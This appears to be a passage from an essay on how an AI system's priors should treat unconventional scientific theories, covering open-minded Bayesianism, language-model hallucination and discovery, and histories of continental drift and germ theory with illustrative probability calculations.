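How much probability to reserve for the catch-all depends on history as well as logic. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists adopted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories as well as the ones they held. Stanford calls these unconceived alternatives and infers that today's scientists are probably missing some too. If so, the catch-all deserves a substantial share of the probability, at least for questions about hidden causes, where rival explanations are easy to overlook.

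A large catch-all is hard to use, however, because it makes no predictions. The inspector can't calculate how probable five positive tests are if the explanation is something nobody has thought of, and so can't update the catch-all by Bayes' rule. Wenmackers and Romeijn respond with what they call open-minded Bayesianism. Most of the time, the inspector reasons only about the theories on the list and treats every probability as conditional on one of them being true. When a new theory turns up, the inspector returns to the priors from before the tests, gives the new theory a prior, and scales down the others in proportion. The inspector then applies the old evidence to all the theories. If the priors were equal, contaminated strips end up 3,125 times more probable than a careless kitchen.

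This lets a late theory catch up immediately, but it only compares the theories on the list. That may be enough for a scientist choosing what to test next. A guardrail has to test whether the risk of harm is above some limit, which requires a probability that does not depend on the list being complete.

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, found that open-minded Bayesianism loses a guarantee that ordinary mixtures have. An ordinary mixture that includes the true theory will eventually predict as well as that theory. Open-minded Bayesianism loses this guarantee because people can keep proposing theories made to fit the past. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed 20 times, and someone proposes that it had to land in exactly that order and will show heads forever after. This theory gives the record a probability of 1, while the fair-coin theory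 gives it about one in a million, so the new theory gains 20 bits over the fair-coin theory. When a later toss shows tails, someone can propose another theory fitted to the longer record.

Their solution limits the priors of new theories and treats each one as though it had predicted the past as well as the system did. Old evidence then neither helps nor hurts a new theory. This restores the guarantee, but it gives a theory no credit for explaining an old puzzle, as general relativity did with Mercury's orbit.

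A prior based on description length also separates these cases. The made-to-fit coin theory has to list all 20 tosses, which takes about 20 extra bits and cancels its advantage. An explanation that covers the same data with a short general rule keeps its advantage. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) extends this idea to every theory that a computer program could express. Each theory gets a prior of 2 to the power of −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Every such theory therefore has a prior before anyone thinks of it.

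No computer can calculate these priors. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every predictor that can run on a computer will fail to learn some computable pattern, and Sterkenburg gives a simple version of the proof. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence of zeros and ones by running the predictor at each step and choosing the digit it considers less likely, or either digit if it rates them equally. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, so it never learns the sequence, even though a computer could generate it by following a rule. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that this also applies to computable approximations to the universal prior. They can run on a real machine, but they lose the guarantee of learning every computable pattern, which made the universal prior attractive. Any AI that someone builds will therefore be unable to learn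 some possible theories, though Putnam's argument does not show that any of them matter to science.

### Monofacts and missing mass

Other researchers study how often a language model will produce a true statement that was not in its training text. They start from an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 50 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly is of a new species is about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The total probability of everything not yet seen is called the missing mass.

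Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this to language models in 2024, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They called a fact that appears exactly once in the training data a monofact. If monofacts make up 20% of the data, about 20% of the facts in further text of the same kind would be new. A model that matches the frequencies of its training data will therefore produce unseen statements about 20% of the time. Kalai and Vempala assumed that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more plausible than another, so almost all of the model's unseen statements will be false. They wanted to explain why models hallucinate, and their argument suits facts that no rule can predict, such as strangers' birthdays.

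Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that it would also make discovery practically impossible. They instead assume a frontier of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible without settling whether they are true. Each of these has a probability of being true between a lower limit α and an upper limit β. Beyond the frontier is a far larger region of arbitrary statements, nearly all false.

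If the statements a model draws from the frontier have an average probability q of being true, it makes q/(1 − q) discoveries for every hallucination. At q = 1/2, the two are equally common. At q = 1/1,000, the model produces 999 false conjectures for each true one. A model that stays close to what is known makes more discoveries per hallucination, but its discoveries will be less ambitious.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove a limit on the share of a model's statements that can be discoveries:

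expected share of discoveries ≤ β × (monofact rate + calibration error + sampling error)

Calibration error measures how far the model departs from the frequencies in the source of its training data. A matching lower limit uses α instead of β, subtracts the errors, and multiplies by the fraction of the model's new statements that land on the frontier. If 20% of the data are monofacts, α is 0.1, β is 0.5, half of the new statements land on the frontier, and the errors are negligible, then discoveries make up between 1% and 10% of what the model produces. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

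The researchers tested the main prediction, that more monofacts lead to more discoveries, by training two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials science task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal with the atoms' identities removed, and had to give the exact formula. The training formulas came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in its September 2025 copy. A monofact here was a combination of elements that occurred only once in the training set. They varied the share of monofacts from zero to 100% while keeping the number of examples the same.

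With 16 attempts per formula, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the new formulas when monofacts made up none of the examples, 22.5% when they made up half, and 27.8% when they made up all. Removing the crystal description lowered the scores, but they still rose by almost the same amount, from 13.9% to 20.6%. In the genomics task, the models had to find a single change to a stretch of 200 DNA letters that would produce given changes in its activity in three types of human cell. Both models again made more discoveries as the share of monofacts rose.

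Further tests ruled out the explanation that monofacts help only by making the training set more varied. A higher share of monofacts still helped when the number of element combinations was fixed at 5,000 in 10,000 examples. Training gpt-oss-20b on the same data three or five times increased its calibration error and eliminated the benefit. On unseen formulas from the same 2024 copy of the database, hallucinations rose along with discoveries, as the theory predicts.

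The effect is real but moderate, and the theorem explains only part of it. The model found more than a fifth of the new formulas without any monofacts. The theorem also covers new examples from the same source as the training data, but the 2025 formulas contained a noticeably different mix of elements.

Recovering a formula is also very different from changing a theory. Every possible answer was written in the same chemical notation, and the model had already learned the chemistry that made an answer correct. But germ theory introduced a kind of cause that explanations based on bad air did not contain. A theory that writers of its time considered absurd might not be on the frontier at all, and if it needs concepts that nobody has formed, the mathematics does not cover it. There would also be no database to check it against. The experiments do suggest that rare material is worth keeping in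 a training set, since a model trained only on well-repeated facts produces fewer new ones.

### When a penalty is correct

If one in a thousand frontier conjectures is true, then a prior of one in a thousand is right for each of them, including the one that turns out to be true. So a penalty of that size, about ten bits, against a theory that was later accepted is not evidence that the prior was mistaken. Continental drift, germ theory and relativity are famous because they succeeded, so a fair test of a prior must also include theories that failed.

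In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation he called N-rays, and other scientists in France soon reported seeing its effects. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed a prism from the apparatus in the dark. Blondlot's team kept reporting the same observations, and belief in the rays soon collapsed outside France.

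Polywater was supposed to be a dense, syrupy form of water that appeared in very thin glass tubes. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, traces it from Soviet papers of 1962, which attracted little notice until an American group reported a confirmation in 1969. Of the 445 publications about polywater, 132 appeared in 1970 and five in 1974, by which time chemists had attributed its odd properties to impurities. Cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion could happen in a tabletop device at room temperature, led to 1,309 publications, with 320 in 1990 and 20 in 2001. *Case Studies in Pathological Science* blames both episodes on a loss of objectivity.

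A model's training data would have included 242 publications about polywater if it covered everything published through 1970. Many papers on such subjects are critical, so this count does not measure support, but it shows that training on text does not always lower the probability of a claim that challenges accepted science. A prior based on the volume of writing would have given polywater a relatively high probability shortly before chemists abandoned it. Recent papers that score as surprising under language models have had similarly mixed outcomes.

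Some challengers are hard to classify. The chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced cold fusion at a press conference on March 23, 1989, and the physicist David Goodstein dated its rejection to a meeting on May 1, less than six weeks later. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that scientists rejected it too quickly and that the question is open again, citing recent government funding in the United States and the European Union. They acknowledge that some of them work in the field. Funding shows that officials think the question is worth asking, but it is much weaker evidence for cold fusion than a demonstration that others can reliably repeat.

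A better argument for pursuing cold fusion is that a cheap source of clean energy would be so valuable that scientists should require less evidence before investigating it further. This is a reason to fund research on an improbable idea, but it doesn't make the idea more probable. A system could therefore give cold fusion a very low prior and still recommend an experiment.

Messinger and colleagues also describe how rejection changes the written record. Goodstein wrote in 1994 that cold fusion had become "a pariah field" and that refereed journals almost never published its papers. Later journals would contain little in its favor, and a language model trained on them could treat this as further evidence against it. But much of this lack of support resulted from the 1989 verdict, so counting both as evidence would count the same judgment twice.

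A prior is calibrated if about 1% of the theories to which it gives 1% turn out to be right. This is different from matching the frequencies of a text. Suppose a century produces 1,000 challengers to established theories, and 10 of them are correct. The table shows how many bits a system loses by giving every challenger the same prior and then learning which ones were right. As before, the numbers are only illustrative.

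| Prior for each challenger | Loss on the 10 winners | Loss on the 990 losers | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 1% | 66 | 14 | 81 |
| 10% | 33 | 150 | 184 |
| 50% | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The calibrated prior of 1% has the lowest total. Someone who looked only at the successful ideas would choose 50%, which has by far the highest. In this example, a prior that is ten times too low raises the total less than one that is ten times too high.

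Calibration alone is a modest achievement, because a system could be calibrated by giving every challenger 1%, which would be no help in choosing between them. A good prior would give more to the ten winners than to the others, based on something other than hindsight. Calibration also depends on which challengers are counted and when. Including every letter from an amateur inventor would make the correct average prior much lower, and a historian who did the count in 1950 would probably have listed continental drift among the failures.

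### Reducing the penalty

The simplest remedy for an overconfident prior is to flatten it by raising every probability to the same power and rescaling. A power of one-half halves every penalty in bits, so a theory that was 20 bits behind is now 10 behind and needs three findings of four bits each to pull ahead instead of six. But flattening also helps every wrong challenger. If an established theory has 1,000 challengers, each 20 bits behind, it starts with a probability of 99.9%. Flattening lowers that to about 51% without any new evidence. A guardrail with such a prior would give too much weight to many imaginary dangers.

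A gentler option is to use the text-trained prior for 99% of the system's probability and divide the remaining 1% equally among, say, 1,000 theories on its list. By the same argument that gives the mixture bound, this adds at most about 0.015 bits to the loss of the text-trained prior alone. Every theory on the list then has a prior of at least 1 in 100,000, which limits its penalty to 16.6 bits. That makes little difference to a theory with a 20-bit penalty, but it would remove most of a 60-bit penalty.

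Neither of these helps a theory that is missing from the list, so a system should reserve some probability for the catch-all. Reserving 10% adds little to the system's total log loss, at most 0.15 bits if one of the known theories is true. Sterkenburg and de Heide's result implies that new theories must draw their probability from a limited reserve, because otherwise a stream of new theories made to fit past data could keep the system from ever settling on the true one. Reserving probability doesn't produce new theories, but a system with a large reserve has reason to keep looking for them, and to be careful where its known theories have been predicting badly.

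Another approach is for the system to treat each paper as a report of what its author believed. Scientist AI's contextualized data would allow this, because each claim stays attached to its source. Suppose 1,000 geologists each write a paper saying that the continents are fixed. If the system treats each paper as independent evidence worth one bit, continental drift falls 1,000 bits behind, and no realistic amount of evidence could make up the difference. But if the papers all rely on the same ten investigations, the gap should be closer to ten bits.

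The penalty may be lower still, because the limit that Gunn and colleagues found for witnesses applies to experts too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that geologists would all have agreed on fixed continents even if the continents moved, because they had learned from the same textbooks and shared the same assumptions. Their agreement then has a Bayes factor of at most 20, or 4.3 bits, however many of them there are. This would remove most of the penalty without any flattening, and it would not reduce the weight of direct measurements. The 5% is hard to estimate, because the system would need to know how often scientists have agreed and been wrong, from a record that also includes the many times they agreed and were right.

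## Continental drift, 1912 to 1967

Continental drift was in print for half a century before most geologists accepted it, so the main question is how a model trained on text about the theory would have rated it. Wegener presented the idea at a geological meeting in Frankfurt in January 1912 and published papers on it the same year. The training data of a model with a cutoff at the end of 1912 would have included these papers and a far larger literature based on the assumption that continents were fixed.

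Most of that literature explained mountains by contraction, the theory that the Earth's surface had wrinkled as the planet cooled and shrank. The historian Oreskes describes two versions of this theory in *Continental Drift*. In Europe, Eduard Suess held that parts of the crust had collapsed to form ocean floors, so dry land could once have joined today's continents. In America, James Dwight Dana held that continents and oceans were permanent. Both versions already faced problems. The folded rocks of the Alps and the Appalachians implied hundreds of miles of shortening, far more than cooling could explain, and physicists had found that radioactivity heats the Earth from within. Surveys also showed that mountains float on denser material below, a principle called isostasy, so light continental rock could not simply sink to become ocean floor.

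Older books would still have filled a training set with contraction theory. *Plate tectonics* (Oreskes, 2011) recounts that in 1921 the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly complained to a colleague about the "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". A complaint like that might never reach print, so a model could have learned how often geologists repeated contraction theory but not that some of them had little trust left in it.

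### Wegener's evidence

Wegener expanded his argument into a book in 1915. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, and a distinctive sequence of rocks in South Africa closely resembles one in Brazil. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of the historical debate, adds that the two continents shared many fossil plants and animals up to a certain period and far fewer afterward, as would be expected if the continents had split apart.

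The traces of ancient glaciers were harder for the established theory to explain, because a sunken land bridge could account for how an animal reached Brazil from Africa but not for why Brazil had been so cold. The traces show that ice covered South Africa, Argentina, southern Brazil, India and Australia about 300 million years ago. If the continents had been where they are now, ice would have covered much of the Southern Hemisphere while the Northern Hemisphere was tropical. Wegener's reconstruction put these lands together around the South Pole, where an ice sheet of ordinary size could have covered them all.

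Critics attacked the observations themselves. The physicist Trefil, in *A Mind Can Be Open Without Being Empty*, recounts that American geologists accused Wegener of misidentifying rocks, including some of the supposed glacial deposits. They also argued that, with so many rock formations on both sides of the Atlantic, a few were bound to match. Wegener's only direct measurement of movement suggested that Greenland was moving away from Europe by about ten meters a year, but the errors were larger than the change. Modern instruments show continents moving at 1.5 to 5 centimeters a year, according to Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* (2026).

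The language of the training set would have mattered too. The English translation of Wegener's book appeared in 1924, so a training set of only English text up to 1920 would have contained little about the theory. In 1922, a reviewer in *Nature* wrote that if the theory proved correct, the change in thinking might resemble the one Copernicus began.

### The missing force

Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents. In 1924 the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys published calculations showing that these forces were far too weak. He also argued from earthquake waves that the Earth's mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust, was too stiff for continents to move through. Wegener knew the problem was unsolved. In 1929 he wrote, "The Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared" (NASA Earth Observatory, *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*).

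The weakness of the forces Wegener proposed should have counted less against drift than the stiffness of the mantle. If half of drift's probability had depended on those forces, refuting them would only have halved that probability, a penalty of one bit, because continents could have moved for another reason. A mantle too stiff for any movement would have ruled out nearly every version of the theory.

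But there was already evidence that the mantle could flow. Scandinavia has been rising since the ice that weighed it down melted, which requires material to move underneath it. The British geologist Arthur Holmes reconciled this with the earthquake evidence by explaining that a material can be rigid under the quick stress of an earthquake and still flow under stress lasting millions of years. In the late 1920s he proposed that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the mantle, which carry the continents. Geologists now accept mantle convection as the cause of plate motion.

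Oreskes therefore rejects the standard explanation that geologists turned drift down because it had no mechanism. The historian Rachel Laudan agrees that the lack of a mechanism was not decisive. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, she argues that geologists had accepted isostasy on strong evidence although it, too, conflicted with a solid Earth, and that they later accepted plate tectonics without knowing what force moves the plates.

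Jeffreys, who was also a leading theorist of probability, never accepted drift. Corneliussen's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change* quotes Oreskes as saying that Jeffreys's view had a strong mathematical basis but did not change as contrary evidence mounted. A better prior alone would not have fixed this failure to update.

### Four national literatures

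A model trained on American geology would probably have given drift the lowest prior. Oreskes traces American hostility to three commitments that geologists had made before they read Wegener:

- They valued the method of multiple working hypotheses, which requires a scientist to weigh several explanations against the observations. Wegener seemed to have chosen a theory first and looked for support afterward.
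- They used a version of isostasy in which mountains stand high because their rock is less dense. Drift would squeeze the crust and make it thicker in some places, which fits a rival version. The American version had predicted measurements across the United States very precisely, so they kept it and rejected drift.
- They interpreted the past through processes they could observe in the present. If the continents had once had a different arrangement, the present was a less reliable guide.

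The isostasy papers could have lowered a model's rating of drift without mentioning the theory, because they made a thickened crust look improbable. The objection to Wegener's method made some statistical sense, since a run of failures is a legitimate reason for a low prior. The American seismologist Harry Fielding Reid pointed out in 1922 that people had often tried to deduce the Earth's features from a single hypothesis, including one based on pentagons and one based on a tetrahedron, and that all these attempts had failed.

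Works in Progress describes a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists in New York as the point at which the question of drift seemed settled in North America. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the meeting mattered much less than a 1928 volume that purported to contain its papers. A model trained on text would have had only the volume to learn from. In it, the Chicago geologist Rollin Chamberlin reported the remark that to believe Wegener, geologists "must forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years".

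In the early 1930s the American geologists Bailey Willis and Charles Schuchert proposed that narrow land bridges had risen between the continents and later sunk. Many geologists accepted the bridges, although the only evidence for them was the fossils they were meant to explain. By 1944 Willis was calling drift a "fairytale" (O'Hara, *Continental Drift*, 2018). *Scientific Consensus Is Almost Never Wrong — Almost* (Inside Science, 2015) describes a geology course its writer took at an American university in the late 1950s without ever hearing Wegener's name.

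German texts would have given a more divided picture. *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007) describes reactions ranging from violent rejection, by prominent scientists whose own theories were at stake, to active acceptance. Trefil adds that theoretical geophysicists in Germany generally supported Wegener and hard-rock geologists generally opposed him. British readers could read both Jeffreys's objections and Holmes's reply.

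South African texts would have been the most favorable to drift. Alexander du Toit, who lived in South Africa, traveled to South America in 1923 to compare the two regions' rocks and published detailed similarities in 1927. His 1937 book on drift had little effect in North America. Works in Progress reports that Europe's colonies and former colonies had fewer supporters of drift than Europe did, but that those supporters made up a larger share of local scientists. It also cites the explanation of Henry Frankel, who wrote a four-volume history of the controversy, that geologists kept notes in such different ways that they mostly trusted people they knew and rocks they had seen. Geologists found drift easy to dismiss if it solved no puzzle in their local rocks.

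A model trained on all four literatures would have had no home region, which could have been an advantage. But the largest literature and the most prolific authors would have dominated its training. The sociologist John Stewart found that the more a scientist had published before taking a position on drift, the more negative that position tended to be. Suppose 80 opponents had written 30 papers each and 20 supporters had written ten each. Counting papers instead of people would raise the odds against drift from 4:1 (two bits) to 12:1 (3.6 bits) without any additional evidence about the Earth.

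### Magnetism on land and at sea

When lava cools, it keeps a weak record of the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. In the 1950s, more sensitive instruments let British physicists read this record in old rocks. Patrick Blackett's group in London concluded that England had turned 30 degrees clockwise and moved north, and that India had moved 7,000 kilometers north.

Keith Runcorn's group first tried to explain such results by a moving magnetic pole. If only the pole had moved, rocks of the same age in Europe and North America should all indicate the same pole position. Instead, the rocks from each continent gave a different path for the pole. The gap between the paths was consistent, and it disappeared if the two continents had once been together. Runcorn came to accept continental drift, though most geologists still did not.

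Dan McKenzie, one of the founders of plate tectonics, later defended their caution on the grounds that the argument from magnetism depended on untested assumptions about the ancient field, and that long chains of reasoning in the earth sciences are rarely correct. If the argument had five independent steps, each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that all five were sound would be only 59%. If a mistake in any step could have produced the same apparent movement, the Bayes factor for drift could not have been much above 2.4, or 1.3 bits.

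Evidence from the ocean floor required fewer inferences. Surveys after the Second World War, many of them funded by the US Navy, revealed a worldwide system of underwater ridges and surprisingly young sediments. In 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess suggested that new ocean floor forms at the ridges and spreads outward, carrying the continents with it. The continents would not have to plow through solid rock, as Wegener had supposed they did.

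In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews saw how to test seafloor spreading. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so a spreading floor should record the reversals as parallel stripes that match on either side of a ridge. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his letters, so a model trained on published papers would have missed his version. One response to the letters called the idea "most appropriate over martinis", according to Lateral Magazine's *Faultlines in geology*.

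In April 1966 Walter Pitman presented a strikingly symmetrical magnetic profile across a ridge in the South Pacific, recorded by the research ship *Eltanin*. One colleague reportedly thought it "too perfect" and suggested that electrical currents in the mantle had caused the pattern. But such currents could not easily explain why the sequence of reversals in the stripes also matched the sequences scientists had worked out by two other methods. In November, Lynn Sykes presented evidence that breaks in the ocean ridges moved as J. Tuzo Wilson had predicted from sea-floor spreading. By the spring of 1967 most American geologists were changing their minds, and later that year McKenzie and Robert Parker described the Earth's surface as a set of rigid moving plates.

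A few geologists thought that the Earth was expanding and that its continents moved apart as it grew. Their theory explained the symmetrical stripes in the profile about as well as drift on an Earth of constant size did, so the profile provided little evidence for one over the other.

### An illustrative calculation

The table compares two systems that see the same evidence about drift, which here means any theory in which continents have moved thousands of kilometers. One system starts with drift ten bits behind, as it might after training on literature that was hostile to drift, and the other starts with drift four bits behind. All the numbers are illustrative, and a historian could reasonably change most of them by a bit or two.

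| Date | Evidence or argument | Bits for drift | Total, starting 10 behind | Total, starting 4 behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912–15 | Coastlines (1), rocks and fossils (2), glaciers (3) | +6 | −4 | +2 |
| 1924 | Jeffreys's objection | −3 | −7 | −1 |
| 1927 | Du Toit's comparison | +1 | −6 | 0 |
| 1929 | Holmes's convection currents | +2 | −4 | +2 |
| Early 1930s | Willis and Schuchert's land bridges | −1 | −5 | +1 |
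| 1950s | Magnetism of rocks on land | +4 | −1 | +5 |
| 1963 | Vine and Matthews's explanation of the stripes | +1 | 0 | +6 |
| April 1966 | The symmetrical profile | +8 | +8 | +14 |
| November 1966 | Movement at breaks in the ridges | +4 | +12 | +18 |

Some of these entries are arguments rather than observations. Holmes's proposal, for example, made the existing evidence less damaging to drift, so it restores most of the bits that Jeffreys's objection subtracted. Eight bits for the profile would be about right if the profile had eight independent features, each with an even chance of matching by accident.

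The system that starts with drift four bits behind favors it from 1929 onward, while the one that starts with drift ten bits behind does not favor it until 1966. The total loss from a low prior is limited for both, but the six-bit difference delays the second system's switch to drift by 37 years because little strong evidence arrived in between. By the end of 1966 the starting point hardly matters, since even a system that began with drift 20 bits behind would put it two bits ahead, at a probability of 80%.

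The profile affects the final result most. Before the 1950s, the result depends mainly on how strong Wegener's original evidence was. If it provided two bits instead of six, the more favorable system would not put drift ahead until the magnetic results of the 1950s.

### Thagard and Nowak's simulation

The philosopher Paul Thagard has criticized Ronald Giere's account of the drift debate for using probabilities that are only metaphorical and hard to test. In *The Explanatory Coherence of Continental Drift*, Thagard and Nowak (1988) instead used their program ECHO, which takes a list of statements about which hypotheses explain which facts.

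*Explanatory coherence* (Thagard, 1989) describes a program that represents each hypothesis or observation as a unit in a network. A hypothesis and a fact it explains support each other, while contradictory statements suppress each other. Observations also have some support of their own. The program searches for the combination of accepted and rejected statements that best satisfies all these links, and accepts a hypothesis if it fits better overall than its competitors. A hypothesis fits better if it explains more facts with fewer assumptions.

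Thagard and Nowak applied this theory to the arguments of Wegener and his opponents, citing his 1929 edition and the 1928 symposium volume. From Wegener's perspective his hypotheses were highly coherent, but from his opponents' perspective they were incoherent with much of what people generally knew. The simulation therefore supports the idea that the national literature a model learned from could have determined its answer, since two careful readers with different background beliefs could reach opposite conclusions.

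But Thagard and Nowak prepared the inputs two decades after geologists had accepted plate tectonics. Someone coding the debate has to decide whether to include the claim that land bridges explain the fossils, and whether to add that isostasy prevents the bridges from sinking. Adding the isostasy claim helps Wegener, and a programmer who knows the outcome may be more likely to add it, even when trying to be fair. ECHO can show that a set of beliefs leads to a verdict, but not that the set is an unbiased record of the 1920s debate.

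A better test would use coders who did not know which side had won. They could work from disguised accounts of debates, including some in which the challenger was wrong. A language model trained only on texts from before plate tectonics could also extract the explanations, though it would still depend on which texts had survived.

### Whether rejection in the 1920s was reasonable

Trefil thinks scientists were "quite right" to reject drift in the 1930s and 1940s, because the data were poor and the fixed-continent theories could accommodate most of them. The paleontologist Gould disagrees. In *The Validation of Continental Drift*, he argues that the direct evidence from rocks on land was just as good when scientists rejected drift as it was later.

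Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, tried to settle whether rejecting drift was rational by using Bayes' rule. They give drift a prior of 5%. They assign a Bayes factor of 9 each to the ancient climates, the fossils and the matching rocks, and 2.25 to the coastlines. The lack of direct evidence of movement (1/9) and the success of the American version of isostasy (4/9) count against drift. The product of these factors is 81, which raises the probability of drift from 5% to 81%. They conclude that rejecting drift was not rational, and that it was at least rational to keep investigating.

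This result depends heavily on treating the climates, fossils and rocks as independent, which gives them a combined Bayes factor of 729. If they counted as a single finding worth 9, the total Bayes factor would fall from 81 to 1, and the probability of drift would stay at 5%. Some overlap is likely, because fossils were part of the climate evidence too. Doubts about Wegener's reporting would have a similar effect. If there was a 10% chance that selective or mistaken reporting had produced all three patterns, their combined Bayes factor could not be much more than 10, and the probability of drift would be about 5%.

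Fano and Macchia may penalize drift too heavily for the failure to detect it. Instruments of the time could not have detected a movement of a few centimeters a year, so that failure was no evidence against slow drift. Removing the penalty from their calculation would raise the result to about 97%. The penalty makes sense only against the much faster movement that Wegener claimed. A system should have given Wegener's exact theory, which was wrong, a lower probability than the general claim that continents move.

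If the prior were ten bits against drift, Fano and Macchia's evidence would give a posterior of only 7%. So even people who agreed about every finding could have disagreed about the theory. Rachel and Larry Laudan argue in *Dominance and the disunity of method* (1989) that scientists also disagree because they apply different standards. Some accept a theory because it explains many known facts, while the strictest wait until it makes a surprising prediction that proves correct. Drift met the first standard early and the second in 1966, when even the strictest scientists could accept it.

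Their critic Matthias Kaiser replies that the dispute can be explained without different standards. Scientists with the same standards could disagree because their theories affected how they interpreted the evidence, and more precise measurements from the sea floor could then bring them to agree. Oreskes has made a related point about the quality of the evidence, which at first consisted of similarities that depended on the observer's judgment and in the 1960s consisted of measurements. This difference explains why American geologists could discount Wegener's evidence, but their ready acceptance of land bridges suggests that they did not hold both sides to the same standard.

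It was therefore reasonable to withhold belief in drift in the 1920s. A careful reader could have given it a probability anywhere from about 5% to well above 50%, depending on how much the findings overlapped. But it was unreasonable to treat drift as a fairytale or ignore chances to test it. The Carnegie Institution of Washington funded du Toit's 1923 journey to South America after Daly pressed it to pay for a test of the theory, which most American geologists thought was wrong.

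## Germ theory, 1840 to 1884

A model trained only on text from before 1840 would have had three centuries of writing about contagion, far more than a model trained on text from before 1912 would have had about drifting continents. In 1546 the Italian physician Girolamo Fracastoro proposed that invisible particles spread disease by direct contact, on contaminated objects and through the air. *Handwashing as a socially co-produced practice* notes that his contemporaries found such particles hard to accept. In the 1650s Hauptmann and Kircher attributed disease to tiny animals, and Royston still described their books in *Historical Sketch of the Progress of Medicine in the Year 1809*. Germ theory had therefore already been conceived by 1840, and a model could have assigned it a probability. The question is how low that probability would have been.

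Germ theory's main rival was miasma, the theory that bad air from swamps, filth or decaying matter causes disease. Many physicians combined the two. An early nineteenth-century review, *Medical Jurisprudence*, reports the general view that vapors from the earth or changes in the air start epidemics, which then spread by contagion.

Jakob Henle's essay of 1840 combined miasma and contagion in a different way. Henle argued that living parasites cause diseases such as smallpox, cholera and one kind of fever after childbirth. He called the parasite a miasma if it came from the surroundings and a contagion if it came from a patient. One of his arguments was that a tiny amount of infectious material can have a huge effect, as a little yeast can ferment a whole vat, and that only living things multiply like this. He could also point to a proven case in animals, muscardine, a contagious disease of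 silkworms caused by a fungus.

A British reviewer of Jakob Henle's *Pathological Investigations* wrote in April 1840 that the hypothesis of living contagion fit the phenomena "better than any other yet imagined". The reviewer's chief objections were that silkworms, in which such parasites had been found, are very different from people, and that nobody had seen them in a human epidemic disease. A model trained on this review might have rated living contagion as fairly probable, though its training text would also have included many books that blamed the air for disease.

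### Handwashing in Vienna

The best numerical evidence of the period comes from the Vienna General Hospital, where the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis became an assistant in the first of two maternity clinics in 1846. Childbed fever, an infection that follows childbirth, killed about 10% of mothers in the first clinic, where medical students trained, and about 3% in the second, where midwives trained. In March 1847 a colleague, Jakob Kolletschka, died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the dead mothers'. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying matter from corpses to the women they examined, and in mid-May he made the doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

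*A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* (Stang, Standl and Poole, 2022) corrected the errors in Semmelweis's figures. From July 1840 to October 1846, 2,117 of 18,793 women in the first clinic died (11.3%). From June 1847 to February 1849, when handwashing was required, 122 of 6,189 died (2.0%).

The strength of this evidence in bits depends on how mortality could have varied without washing. If deaths were independent, the evidence for a change in the death rate would exceed 450 bits. But childbed fever came in outbreaks, so a fairer calculation uses whole months. Semmelweis's tables give figures for 76 months from January 1841 to May 1847, and mortality was below 5% in 22 of them. It was then below 5% in all 21 months of washing. If months were independent and washing had no effect, the chance of this would be (22/76)²¹, which corresponds to about 38 bits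 of evidence.

Good months also tended to follow one another. Before washing, 13 of 22 months below 5% were followed by another such month, compared with 9 of 52 worse months. May 1847 was a bad month, so at those rates the chance of 21 good months in a row after it is 9/52 × (13/22)²⁰, or about 1 in 210,000.

| If washing had no effect | Bits of evidence for an effect |
|---|---|
| Each death is independent | More than 450 |
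| Each month is independent | 38 |
| Good months come in runs, as they did before | 18 |

Even the last figure is slightly too high, because it assumes that washing was certain to keep every month below 5%. If it had a 95% chance of doing so each month, the evidence would be worth about 16 bits. The 5% limit was also chosen with the results in view. Still, 16 bits would turn odds of a thousand to one against washing into odds of about 64 to one in its favor.

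Other explanations account poorly for the fall in the first clinic's mortality, from 11.4% in 1846 to 1.3% in 1848. Mortality in the second clinic also fell over the same period, from 2.8% to 1.3%, but the same proportional improvement would have brought the first clinic's rate down only to about 5%. The hospital had sometimes moved sick women to other wards, where their deaths did not count against the clinic, but Semmelweis wrote that these transfers stopped when washing began. Stang and colleagues calculate that the hospital would have had to hide about 360 deaths in 1848 to produce the fall.

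The drop in mortality to 4.9% between November 1846 and March 1847 was harder for Semmelweis to explain, because it came before anyone washed with chlorine. He argued that mortality fell because another assistant, Breit, had replaced him and rarely performed autopsies. Semmelweis returned on March 20 and resumed dissecting corpses in the mornings before examining patients. In April, mortality rose to 18.3%.

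### Why washing worked

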